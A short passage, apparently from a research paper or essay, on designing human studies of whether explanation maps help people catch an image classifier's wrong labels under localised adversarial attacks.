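| People predict the network's output for new images | Have they learned how the network behaves? |
| People accept or reject the network's labels | Does the map help them catch mistakes? |

A map may correctly mark the attacked region and still not help a person tell whether the label is wrong, because the region looks normal. It may also help a person spot wrong labels for a bad reason, for instance by making them suspicious of every label, as a map of random spots might. A study therefore needs images with correct labels as well as wrong ones, and control maps that do not depend on the network.

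The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues has both, but its attacks covered the whole image, so there was no attacked region for a map to highlight. Repeating it with localised attacks would show whether people reject more wrong labels when a map marks the right region. One group could see the true attacked region instead of an explainer's map. If that did not help them, a more accurate explainer would not help either, and people would need to know what the network had detected in that region.
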